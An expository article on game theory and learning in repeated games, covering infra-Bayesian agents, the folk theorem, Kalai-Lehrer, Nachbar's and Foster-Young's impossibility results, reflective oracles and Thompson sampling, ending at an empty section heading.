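# Infra-Bayesian agents in games: learning, equilibrium and bargaining

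## Repeated games and learners that reason with sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and choose well when it cannot describe its whole environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent works with hypotheses that assign a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent can also use hypotheses that constrain some events and leave others open. The framework grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's Learning Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda, and Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a step-by-step introduction to it. The theory is a natural fit for games because a player can hardly have a complete model of an opponent as complex as itself, especially when the opponent may be trying to model the player in turn. Researchers who study infra-Bayesian agents in games want to know what these agents can learn about each other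 and whether their play settles on efficient outcomes.

### Two games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game in strategic form as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function that gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. All players choose at once. If the same players play the same game round after round, economists call the one-round game the stage game and the whole sequence the repeated game.

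Two stage games will serve throughout. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hunt stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunt rabbit** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game. The stag hunt has two equilibria without randomness, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbit. It also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which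 are probability distributions over actions. If each player hunts stag half the time, hunting stag gives an average payoff of 2 × ½ = 1, the same as hunting rabbit, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is inefficient because both players prefer mutual cooperation. An outcome where only one player defects is efficient, because every other outcome is worse for the defector. In the stag hunt, only the joint stag hunt is efficient. Stag hunters therefore agree on the best outcome and need only trust each other to go for it, while each player in the prisoner's dilemma prefers defecting alone, which is also efficient, to mutual cooperation.

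A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because defecting always yields at least 1 and a player who cooperates with probability q gets only 1 − q against a defector. In the stag hunt it is also 1, which a player can secure by hunting rabbit.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when the player responds as well as possible. If the other prisoner cooperates with probability c, the best reply is to defect, which yields 1 + 2c. This is lowest at c = 0, so the minimax payoff is 1. In the stag hunt, if the other player hunts stag with probability s, the best reply yields the larger of 2s and 1, so the minimax payoff is again 1.

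With two players and mixed strategies, the maximin and minimax payoffs always coincide. Without mixing they can differ. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same face and loses 1 if the faces differ. A player who must commit to heads or tails can guarantee only −1, but an opponent who must also commit cannot hold it below +1. If both players can randomise, the maximin and minimax payoffs are both 0. With three or more players, the two payoffs can differ even with mixing. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that opponents who coordinate through a random device hidden from a player may hold its payoff lower than opponents who randomise separately.

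### Repetition and the folk theorem

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives an action, or a mixed action, after every possible history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

Players compare streams of payoffs by discounting. If a player receives r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its payoff in the repeated game is

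Σ (1 − γ) γⁿ rₙ, summed over all rounds n = 0, 1, 2, …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so that a steady 2 per round is worth exactly 2. At γ = 0.9 the first ten rounds carry about 65% of the total weight, and at γ = 0.99 they carry less than 10%. Early losses hardly matter to a patient player, which is why so many results about learning concern the limit where γ approaches 1: a learner pays for its mistakes early.

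Repeating a game changes which outcomes rational players can sustain. Against grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating forever yields 2, while defecting at once yields 3 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, for a discounted average of at most 3(1 − γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ. Cooperation is at least as good when γ ≥ ½, so two grim-trigger players are then in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin find the same threshold in their prisoner's dilemma example, where less patient players must defect every round in equilibrium. If both players know which round is the last, however, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, since they have no future cooperation to protect in the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

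Grim trigger is a special case of a more general construction. A combination of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can reach it as an average over the cells of the payoff table, for instance by rotating through them in fixed proportions. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, states that every feasible combination in which each player gets more than its minimax payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, if the players are patient enough. In Fudenberg and Maskin's short proof, the players follow a plan that yields the desired payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff forever after. A patient enough player loses more from this punishment than it gains by departing from the plan.

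Such threats may not be credible, because punishing can hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in two-player games the result still holds if every punishment must be worth carrying out. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can punish simply by reverting to mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the stage game and gives both players their minimax payoff. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, derives this from a 1971 theorem of James Friedman's.

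The feasible payoff pairs of the prisoner's dilemma fill a rhombus with corners (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). Requiring at least 1 for each player leaves a kite with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), which has half the area of the rhombus. By the theorem, every point of the kite where both players get more than 1 is an equilibrium payoff for patient players. Only the points on the kite's two upper edges, which meet at (2, 2), are efficient, and some of these are unequal. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other defects in every fourth round, they average 1.5 and 2.25. Players can also be in a wasteful equilibrium where they cooperate in one round out of ten, defect in the rest and earn 1.1 each. The threat of never cooperating again can sustain this, but it requires more patience than full cooperation does. A player who defects in the cooperative round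 gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every tenth round after that, which is a net loss only if γ is above about 0.93. In the stag hunt, players can likewise be in equilibrium at 1.5 each by hunting rabbit every other round, although both would rather hunt stag every time.

Economists have mostly accepted this abundance of equilibria. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, observes that the usual analysis describes the large set of equilibria and sometimes implicitly assumes that players coordinate on a cooperative one where it exists. But the folk theorem does not explain how players who start out ignorant of one another would reach an equilibrium, where each player's strategy already fits the others' strategies, or why they would reach (2, 2) rather than (1.1, 1.1).

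The simple version of the theorem also assumes every player sees every action. Wolitzky gives an example in which two partners observe only a noisy shared signal of each other's effort. Under grim trigger, a bad signal eventually occurs by chance and permanently ends their cooperation. As the partners become more patient, their average payoff falls toward that of never working.

### Learners with one distribution and learners with many

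In the standard account, a player who does not know the others' strategies treats them like any other unknown. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker classes the acts of other agents with chance events and natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world. A Bayesian player therefore starts with a prior, a probability for each strategy that another player might be using. After each round it multiplies each strategy's probability by the probability of the observed action under that strategy, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It always plays a best response, the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff given its current beliefs.

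Suppose that a Bayesian player in the prisoner's dilemma gives probability ½ to an opponent who always cooperates and ½ to one who plays grim trigger, with γ = 0.9. Cooperating forever yields 2 against either opponent. Defecting forever yields 3 against the unconditional cooperator and 1.2 against grim trigger, an average of 2.1, so the player defects. If it always cooperated, its beliefs would stay at ½ and ½, because the two opponents behave identically until the player defects. Defecting once would reveal which opponent it faces, but grim trigger would then defect forever.

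Bayesian updating leads to good predictions if the prior gives positive weight to what the other player actually does. This condition, called the grain of truth, is hard for players of equal complexity to meet. Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be an incomplete description. Its basic object is the credal set, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* defines as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. For example, if an urn holds 100 red and black balls and an observer knows only that at most 25 are red, the probability of drawing red may be anything from 0 to ¼, and the observer has no grounds for calling one value more likely than another. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, and the distributions within those limits form a credal set. The set is convex because an observer who cannot exclude either of two distributions cannot exclude a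 random choice between them. It is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, so a worst case always exists. To this observer, a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black is worth at least ¾, and one that pays 1 if it is red is worth at least 0.

In a game, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis limits the other player's strategy without settling it. Take "the other player never defects first": in every round before which the agent has always cooperated, the other cooperates too. Once the agent has defected, the other may do anything. Tit-for-tat satisfies this partial model, and so do grim trigger, unconditional cooperation and countless strategies that no one has named. The agent does not divide its belief among them. It evaluates each of its own strategies by the lowest payoff that any of them could inflict, and picks the strategy for which this lowest payoff is highest. The resulting number is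 the value of the hypothesis, the best payoff that the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true:

V(h, γ) = max over own strategies π of [ min over strategies σ allowed by h of U(π, σ, γ) ]

Here U is the discounted payoff. For the set "never defects first", the calculation is the same as for grim trigger, because grim trigger is the worst case in the set. Permanent cooperation guarantees 2. After the player defects, the worst response is permanent defection, so defecting immediately guarantees 3 − 2γ, and defecting after a few rounds guarantees an amount in between. A player with γ above ½ therefore cooperates, and the value is 2.

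Worst-case reasoning over everything imaginable would be useless here. An agent whose only hypothesis was "the other may do anything" would defect forever, secure its maximin payoff of 1, and never find out whether cooperation was on offer. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by holding an ordinary prior across its hypotheses. It takes the worst case inside each hypothesis and then averages these worst cases by their prior weights ζ(h), choosing the strategy π that maximises

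Σ ζ(h) · min over σ allowed by h of U(π, σ, γ), summed over the hypotheses h.

Suppose the agent gives weight z to "never defects first" and 1 − z to "anything may happen". If it always defects, it is guaranteed 3 − 2γ under "never defects first" and 1 under "anything may happen". If it plays grim trigger, it is guaranteed 2 under "never defects first". Under "anything may happen", the worst case is an opponent who defects from the start, so the agent earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, a total of γ. In the weighted sum, grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting when z is at least (1 − γ)/γ, and if γ is above ½, no other strategy beats both. The required weight is one ninth at γ = 0.9 and one ninety-ninth at γ = 0.99. A patient agent will therefore try cooperation even when it gives little weight to "never defects first", because a failed attempt lowers its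 payoff in only one round.

Hypotheses of this kind classify each action as either possible or impossible, so updating on evidence is simple. If the other player defects unprovoked, the agent discards "never defects first", falls back on "anything may happen" and defects. Hypotheses about frequencies need statistical tests, and the general rule for updating them must also track what the agent would have earned if events had gone differently.

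Because of this caution, the agent that relies on "never defects first" gets 2 per round forever against an unconditional cooperator, when it could have got 3. It would exploit such an opponent only if its prior also gave enough weight to the narrower hypothesis "the other always cooperates". At even weights and γ = 0.9, its calculation would then match that of the Bayesian player above, who defects and ends up worse off for it against grim trigger. In return for the lower payoff, the agent gets a guarantee that covers every opponent within the hypothesis, including those it could never have listed. The order in which a learner takes up its hypotheses also matters. A learner that acts on the most rewarding hypothesis it has not yet refuted, instead of averaging over all of them, will start by demanding 3 and lower its demand only when its opponent doesn't meet it. Kosoy's circle calls this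 behaviour haggling.

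## Why Bayesian players can fail to learn each other's strategies

The hope that Bayesian players will learn to play an equilibrium rests on a theorem from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). The theorem covers infinitely repeated games with any number of players. The players are Bayesians of the kind described in the previous section, and each knows its own payoffs and sees every action. They need not know each other's payoffs or share the same beliefs. The one demanding assumption is that each player's belief gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use. A grain of truth in each player's prior is enough to satisfy it. Under these conditions, every player's forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

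### Why the theorem holds

The first half of the argument is about forecasts. Suppose player 1's prior gives weight w to the strategy that player 2 really uses. Then whatever player 2 does, player 1 gave that sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. The ratio of true to believed probability never exceeds 1/w, so its logarithm never exceeds ln(1/w). But every bad forecast pushes that logarithm up on average. With two actions, a forecast that misses the true probability by d adds at least 2d² in expectation. Adding up the rounds gives

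expected value of Σ 2dₙ² ≤ ln(1/w), summed over all rounds n.

With w = 1/1000, the right-hand side is about 6.9. Each forecast that misses by 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the left-hand side, so player 1 should expect at most about 345 such misses in an endless game. Kalai and Lehrer's own result is stronger because it covers forecasts of the whole future, not only the next round.

The second half of the argument shows that accurate forecasts lead to equilibrium. A best response to an accurate forecast is nearly a best response to the other player's actual strategy, except that player 1 may still be wrong about how player 2 would answer moves that player 1 never makes. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes how Kalai and Lehrer solve this problem by replacing each strategy with one that reacts to the untried moves in the way the other player expects.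 The path of play stays the same, and the new strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

### A class of strategies that works

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates a prisoner's dilemma example from Kalai and Lehrer's paper. The strategy g(t) cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, but starts defecting forever sooner if either player defects before then. Here t can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity, which gives ordinary grim trigger. Each player believes the other uses one of these strategies.

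Any best response to such a belief is also on the list. Once someone has defected, the player expects its opponent to defect forever and can do no better than defect too. Before that, the player only has to choose when to first defect, and each choice corresponds to one of the g(t).

Suppose the payoffs are those of the previous section, γ = 0.9, and both players give probability ½ to grim trigger, ¼ to g(0), ⅛ to g(1), 1/16 to g(2) and so on. Cooperating until the other defects then has an expected average payoff of 1.5, against 1.15 for defecting at once. Each round of mutual cooperation lets the players rule out another of the g strategies, which makes cooperating still more attractive. Both players therefore play grim trigger. Each player's probability that the other is playing it rises from ½ to ⅔ after one round, ⅘ after two, and above 0.999 after ten.

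Other priors lead to mutual defection. If both players are nearly certain that the other will play g(5), each plans to defect in round 5, one round before they expect the other to defect. Both therefore defect in round 5, learn that they faced g(4), and defect forever after. The theorem still holds, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. A grain of truth ensures that players learn to predict each other's behaviour, but they can do so perfectly and still get a payoff of only 1.

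### Best responses that leave the class

The trigger strategies are a narrow list, and a player facing an unknown opponent would want a broader one. But a prior can give positive weight to at most countably many strategies, and even a game with two actions has uncountably many. Nachbar shows that the problem affects any rule that forecasts the opponent's next action from the history of play, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the opponent can go left or right. One possible opponent always goes left when the rule gives left a probability of ½ or less, and always goes right otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is off by at least ½ in every round.

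So each player must restrict its beliefs to some smaller class of strategies, but its best response to those beliefs tends to lie outside the class. Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match. Suppose each player believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives some weight to each. If both players used one of these strategies, each would learn to predict the other. But none of the three is a best response, because a player who sees a run of heads should take advantage of it, and none of these strategies reacts to what the other player does.

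One optimal strategy for player 1 is to play either side in the first round and then stick forever with whatever player 2 showed in that round. Player 2's counterpart is to stick with the opposite of player 1's first coin. If both do this, each repeats the same side from the second round on, and the loser of the first round wins every later one. For example, if both show heads in round 1, player 1 then plays heads forever and player 2 plays tails forever, so player 1 loses every round after the first. Player 1 sees one head and then only tails, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin, against which heads is as good as tails. It therefore keeps expecting to break even while it loses 1 per round.

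In equilibrium, both players toss fair coins, and that pair of strategies is on the list. But tossing a coin is optimal over the whole game only for a player who gives no weight to the two constant strategies. So both players would toss coins only if their beliefs were already in equilibrium before the first round.

### Nachbar's theorem

Adding more strategies to those a player considers possible doesn't help. If a player expects an opponent of limited complexity, such as one that remembers only the last ten rounds, the player's best response must exploit whatever it might learn about such opponents, which makes that response more complex than any of them. Raising the limit also raises the complexity of the best response. Nachbar (1997) concludes that in many repeated games each player will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play.

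The more general version is Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which came out in a journal in 2005. Fix any beliefs, and let each player have a set of strategies, which one can think of as the strategies the other player considers possible. Nachbar proves that, in a large class of games, three conditions cannot hold together:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from these sets, their forecasts of the next round become accurate, except in a vanishing fraction of rounds.
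- Consistency: however small the tolerance, each player's own set contains a strategy that stays within that tolerance of a best response after every history the player considers possible.
- Diversity: for every randomising strategy, a set also contains a deterministic one that sticks to actions the original plays with at least some fixed probability. For every deterministic strategy of one player and every way of translating its actions into the other's, the other's set contains a strategy that makes the translated moves, again except in a vanishing fraction of rounds.

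The diversity condition holds if players who consider a strategy possible also consider its trivial variants possible, and if they treat both sides alike. The sets in the coin example satisfy the condition, as do the strategies with a ten-round memory and the strategies that a computer program can carry out.

The proof finds an "evil twin" for each strategy. For any deterministic strategy of player 1 in matching pennies, diversity ensures that player 2's set contains a strategy that plays the opposite coin in almost every round. Suppose player 2 used it. By learnability, player 1 would come to predict this, and would then expect to lose about 1 per round by continuing, although it could break even by tossing a coin. So player 1's strategy is not a best response after a history that player 1 considered possible, and consistency fails. This holds even if player 2 never uses the twin. Randomising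 does not help, because a randomised strategy can be a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are also best responses.

Under the theorem, the three conditions conflict for sufficiently impatient players if neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. They conflict at every level of patience if, in addition, the most a player can guarantee itself with a single fixed action is strictly below its minimax payoff.

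| Stage game | Weakly dominant action | Guarantee from one fixed action | Minimax payoff | The conditions conflict for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 1 | 1 | Not covered |
| Stag hunt | None | 1 | 1 | Impatient players |
| Matching pennies | None | −1 | 0 | All players |

The trigger strategies above are not a counterexample, because the theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem leaves the question open for the stag hunt with patient players. Nachbar knew of no game of this kind in which all three conditions hold, but did not prove that there is none. The stronger result covers battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places, and many other coordination games.

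The 1997 paper left largely unresolved whether the conflict persists when players can randomise and need only play nearly optimally. The later proof shows that the conflict remains in this case.

### When players do not know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's theorem depends on which strategies the players consider possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, allow any beliefs and any learning rule based on observed actions, but assume that each player's payoffs are private.

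Their example is matching pennies played for small prizes such as an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke and a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose first that players care only about the current round, and that each can predict the other. If either player is certain to choose one side, the other will foresee this and also make a definite choice. No pair of definite choices suits both players, so one of them must have predicted wrongly. At least one player must therefore be randomising, and a rational player randomises only when it is exactly indifferent. If player B randomises while believing that A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's liking for the four prizes must satisfy one exact equation. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so B could hold at most about a million different forecasts, while B's tastes come from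 a continuous range. The chance that they satisfy any of the corresponding equations is zero, and the same holds for every later round.

The proof is harder for patient players, because they might use long conditional plans that are predictable without any randomising. Foster and Young rule this out using the fact that the game is nearly zero-sum. Each player can secure roughly 0 by tossing a fair coin, and the two payoffs add up to roughly 0, so if both players forecast well, neither can expect much more than 0. But if one player were predictable even for a single round, the other could win that round, toss coins afterwards, and expect clearly more than 0. Accurate forecasts would therefore require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. To do that, they would have to be indifferent throughout, which again has probability zero.

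The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all actions with positive probability. Before play starts, a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff. The players are perfectly rational and can have any discount factors below 1. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all draws, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, at least one player's belief must therefore violate their condition for almost all payoffs in these games. Even players whose beliefs make the best possible use of what past play reveals about the other's payoffs fail in this way, because they can be right about the average opponent but wrong about nearly every particular one.

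Foster and Young prove a much weaker result for games in general. If normally distributed amounts are added to the payoffs of any finite game, learning fails with positive probability, because a large enough draw can turn any game into something close to matching pennies. That probability may be tiny in a stag hunt if the added amounts have small variance.

### What the impossibility results leave open

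Players can still learn each other's strategies if their beliefs happen to fit together. Nachbar stresses that the theorem does not make failure certain or even likely. It shows only that rationality and open-mindedness alone do not guarantee successful learning. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and its own best responses, using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

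Another response is to weaken the learnability requirement. Nachbar requires that a player could learn to predict any strategy in the set, even one that no sensible opponent would use. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that convergence to equilibrium requires only that optimal play be learnable. He shows that a suitably modified condition is consistent in many of the games to which Nachbar's theorem applies, including coordination games. This leaves a gap in the case against Bayesian learning, because an evil twin matters much less if no optimising player would use it. The weaker requirement does not help in Foster and Young's zero-sum games with private payoffs, where learning fails whatever the players believe.

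Players can also stop being Bayesian. In Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the other's strategy, often tests it against recent play, and adopts a new one when it fails. The player's strategy is always within a small margin of a best response to its current hypothesis. The earlier results do not apply here because these players do not update by Bayes' rule or optimise exactly.

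### Prediction and payoff

Players can also do well without predicting each other correctly. The classic example is fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will act as it has on average in the past, and best-responds to that. Such a player is in effect a Bayesian who believes that the other chooses each action with a fixed, unknown probability. In matching pennies both players are wrong about this, since neither randomises. But their beliefs approach fifty-fifty, and all four combinations of coins come up equally often in the long run. Both players therefore break even, as they would in equilibrium, and Nachbar calls this failure of prediction "not necessarily a disaster". A player could also break even on average without any learning, by tossing a coin every round.

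In the stag hunt, the same rule can leave both players with low payoffs. A player using fictitious play hunts stag if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Suppose player 1 starts out believing that player 2 will hunt stag with probability 0.6, player 2 believes the same of player 1 with probability 0.4, and both beliefs are weak enough for one observation to move them past ½. In the first round, player 1 hunts stag alone and gets 0, while player 2 hunts rabbit and gets 1. Each updates on what it saw, so in the second round player 1 hunts rabbit and player 2 hunts stag alone. They alternate like this forever. Both beliefs approach ½, and both players expect 1 per round but average ½. Either could have had 1 per round by always hunting rabbit. Neither notices the alternation because its beliefs don't allow for that possibility.

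These players failed because they trusted a wrong model completely. The loser in the coin example did the same, and earned −1 when it could have earned 0. A player who falls back on its maximin payoff when its model goes wrong avoids such losses, but to reach the joint stag hunt it must rely on something about the other player. This can be far less than a full forecast. An infra-Bayesian learner, for instance, may need only a true but incomplete hypothesis, such as "the other hunts stag as long as I do".

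## First position: build a class of strategies that contains the players themselves

One reply to the impossibility results leaves Bayesian theory as it is and attributes the failure to the classes of strategies that theorists gave their players. On this view, Kalai and Lehrer were right that players with a grain of truth learn to predict each other, and lacked only a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about it. The class of trigger strategies in the previous section contains its own best responses, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat breaks this property. Adding the missing best responses one at a time doesn't repair it, because each addition changes the other player's beliefs, and that player's best response may then be missing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues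 (2025) describe this loop in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and conclude that the class must be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the optimal players defined over it.

Computable strategies, those a computer program can carry out, form a broad class. But a player who considers all of them possible generally needs more than a program to respond optimally, so its own strategy is outside the class. Leike and colleagues get around this by giving all programs the same extra power.

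### Programs that can ask about themselves

Suppose each player is a program and knows the other's code. Player 1 could run player 2's program to see what it will do. If player 2 does the same, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither ever moves. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, replace the simulation with a question. A query names a program T, an input and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. T may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle. The oracle must follow three rules:

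- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.
- In all other cases either answer is allowed, and so is a random choice between them.

The last rule covers exact equality and programs that may run forever. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues also require its answers to switch at a single point between 0.3 and 0.5, so the oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

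Random answers remove a contradiction that would otherwise make such an oracle impossible. Let T be a program that asks the oracle whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, T always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, T always outputs 1, so the answer is false in both cases. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability q, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below ½, this probability is above ½, and the rules require the oracle to always answer yes. If q is above ½, they require it to always answer no. Only q = ½ is consistent, because T then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, where the rules allow any answer. Matching pennies has the same structure, because the players have no consistent pair of choices unless they randomise.

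It remains to show that one oracle can satisfy the rules for every program at once. Wyeth and colleagues represent a candidate oracle by two tables. One lists the oracle's probability of answering yes to each query. The other lists, for each program at each stage of its run, the probability of each output. Any pair of tables determines a set of updated pairs:

- The new query table has yes wherever p is below the probability in the output table, no wherever p is above it, and any value where they are equal.
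- The new output table moves each program forward by one step. A program that has just output 1 gets probability 1 for that output. A coin toss averages the entries for the two stages that can follow, and a query averages them with the weights in the query table.

A pair that belongs to its own set of updates is a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky Fan's version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a pair exists if the space of tables is compact and convex, each set of updates is closed, convex and non-empty, and limits of updates are again updates. The sets of updates are convex because the oracle can answer randomly at equality. If it had to answer a plain yes or no there, the permitted values for the contrary program above would be only 0 and 1, which would exclude the solution at ½.

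The original existence proof gave no way to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues describe a search that finds one. They put all queries in a list. At stage k, the search assigns answers to the first k queries, with probabilities in steps of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs they ask about for k steps to check for violations of the rules. It then refines these answers for the next stage, and backtracks if no refinement passes the check. A true reflective oracle, rounded off, passes at every stage, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so its answers eventually stop changing. An oracle found this way is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, but with no guarantee of how close any guess is.

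### Best responses that stay in the class

The class that solves the problem consists of every strategy that a program can carry out by tossing coins and querying one fixed reflective oracle. Programs can be listed, so a prior can give positive weight to each. Some programs never choose an action, and no ordinary program can identify all of them, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities so that every program defines a complete strategy.

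Best responses stay in the class because the oracle can break ties. A player can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but cannot tell from estimates whether two values are exactly equal. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b). The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(V(a) − V(b) + 1) and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½. If a is worth 0.8 and b is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the player takes a. If b is worth more, the answer is no and the player takes b. If they are worth the same, the answer may be random, but both actions are optimal.

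In 2016, Leike and colleagues concluded that convergence to approximate equilibrium in known repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, as long as every player knows that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, correct this claim. Players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, but the theorem does need a class of strategies that meets its conditions. The later paper constructs this class and proves that it meets the conditions, neither of which the earlier paper had done. It also extends the oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number.

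The construction uses a belief about the opponent that is itself a strategy in the class. For each strategy in the class, this belief gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has under that strategy, so every player has a grain of truth. Suppose all players hold such beliefs about each other, know their own payoffs, see all actions and use optimal strategies from the class. Then with probability 1, and for any margin ε, play eventually comes within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. In matching pennies, very impatient players of this kind end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when heads and tails have equal expected value. No rule requires the players to randomise, and a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response.

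Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class fails his diversity condition. It fails because some randomising strategies in the class have no deterministic counterpart there that takes only actions they might take. For example, one strategy asks the oracle in round t what the t-th program on the list is more likely to do, and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, say at number 500. In round 500 it takes an action that the strategy doing the opposite is certain to avoid, so it cannot be the counterpart.

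Wyeth and colleagues also exclude the randomly perturbed payoffs of Foster and Young's theorem, because the games in their own theorem must be computable and a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never computable. They note that the oracle's freedom in completing unfinished programs lets two actions have exactly equal values, which Foster and Young's argument rules out. Both theorems are therefore correct, but the convergence result covers a set of payoffs that has probability zero in Foster and Young's model. Whether this matters depends on whether actual payoffs have unlimited precision, which a player that is itself a program could not represent.

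### Players who do not know the game

Players may also not know the game, or even that other players exist. Leike and colleagues show that a grain of truth is then not enough. Their example is matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round against the other's strategy, player 1 by always playing heads and player 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads.

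Neither player changes its play because each has a dogmatic prior, which assigns high probability to getting a payoff of 0 forever after any departure from its routine. If player 2 assigns this outcome a probability of 0.9, it expects at most 0.1 from departing, less than the ⅓ it gets now. Since it never departs, it never sees evidence against this belief. Its predictions about what it does see are accurate, but the play is far from any equilibrium.

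Thompson sampling avoids this trap by adding exploration. The player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis until only a small fraction of the discounted future is left, then draws again. This fraction shrinks over time, so the player keeps later hypotheses for longer. At γ = 0.9, less than half of the discounted future is left after 7 rounds, and less than 1% after 44. Both papers report that if all players use Thompson sampling over the class, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing an ε-best response converges to 1. The strategies are limit-computable, like the oracle.

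This guarantee still allows exploration to do lasting harm, however, because it compares the player only with the best it could do from the point it has already reached. Suppose a Thompson sampler in the prisoner's dilemma faces grim trigger, with γ = 0.9, and gives probability ¾ to grim trigger and ¼ to unconditional cooperation. A Bayesian with these beliefs cooperates forever, since that yields 2 and defecting yields 1.65 on average. The sampler has a ¼ chance at each draw of assuming that its opponent cooperates unconditionally, and then it defects. The chance that it avoids this for ten draws is about 6%. After the sampler's first defection, grim trigger defects forever, so the sampler's best response is to defect too, and this outcome satisfies the theorem.

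Leike and colleagues also note that players do not learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so their strategies may be poor replies in situations that never arise. They consider this unavoidable for players who don't know the game.

### A short menu for language models

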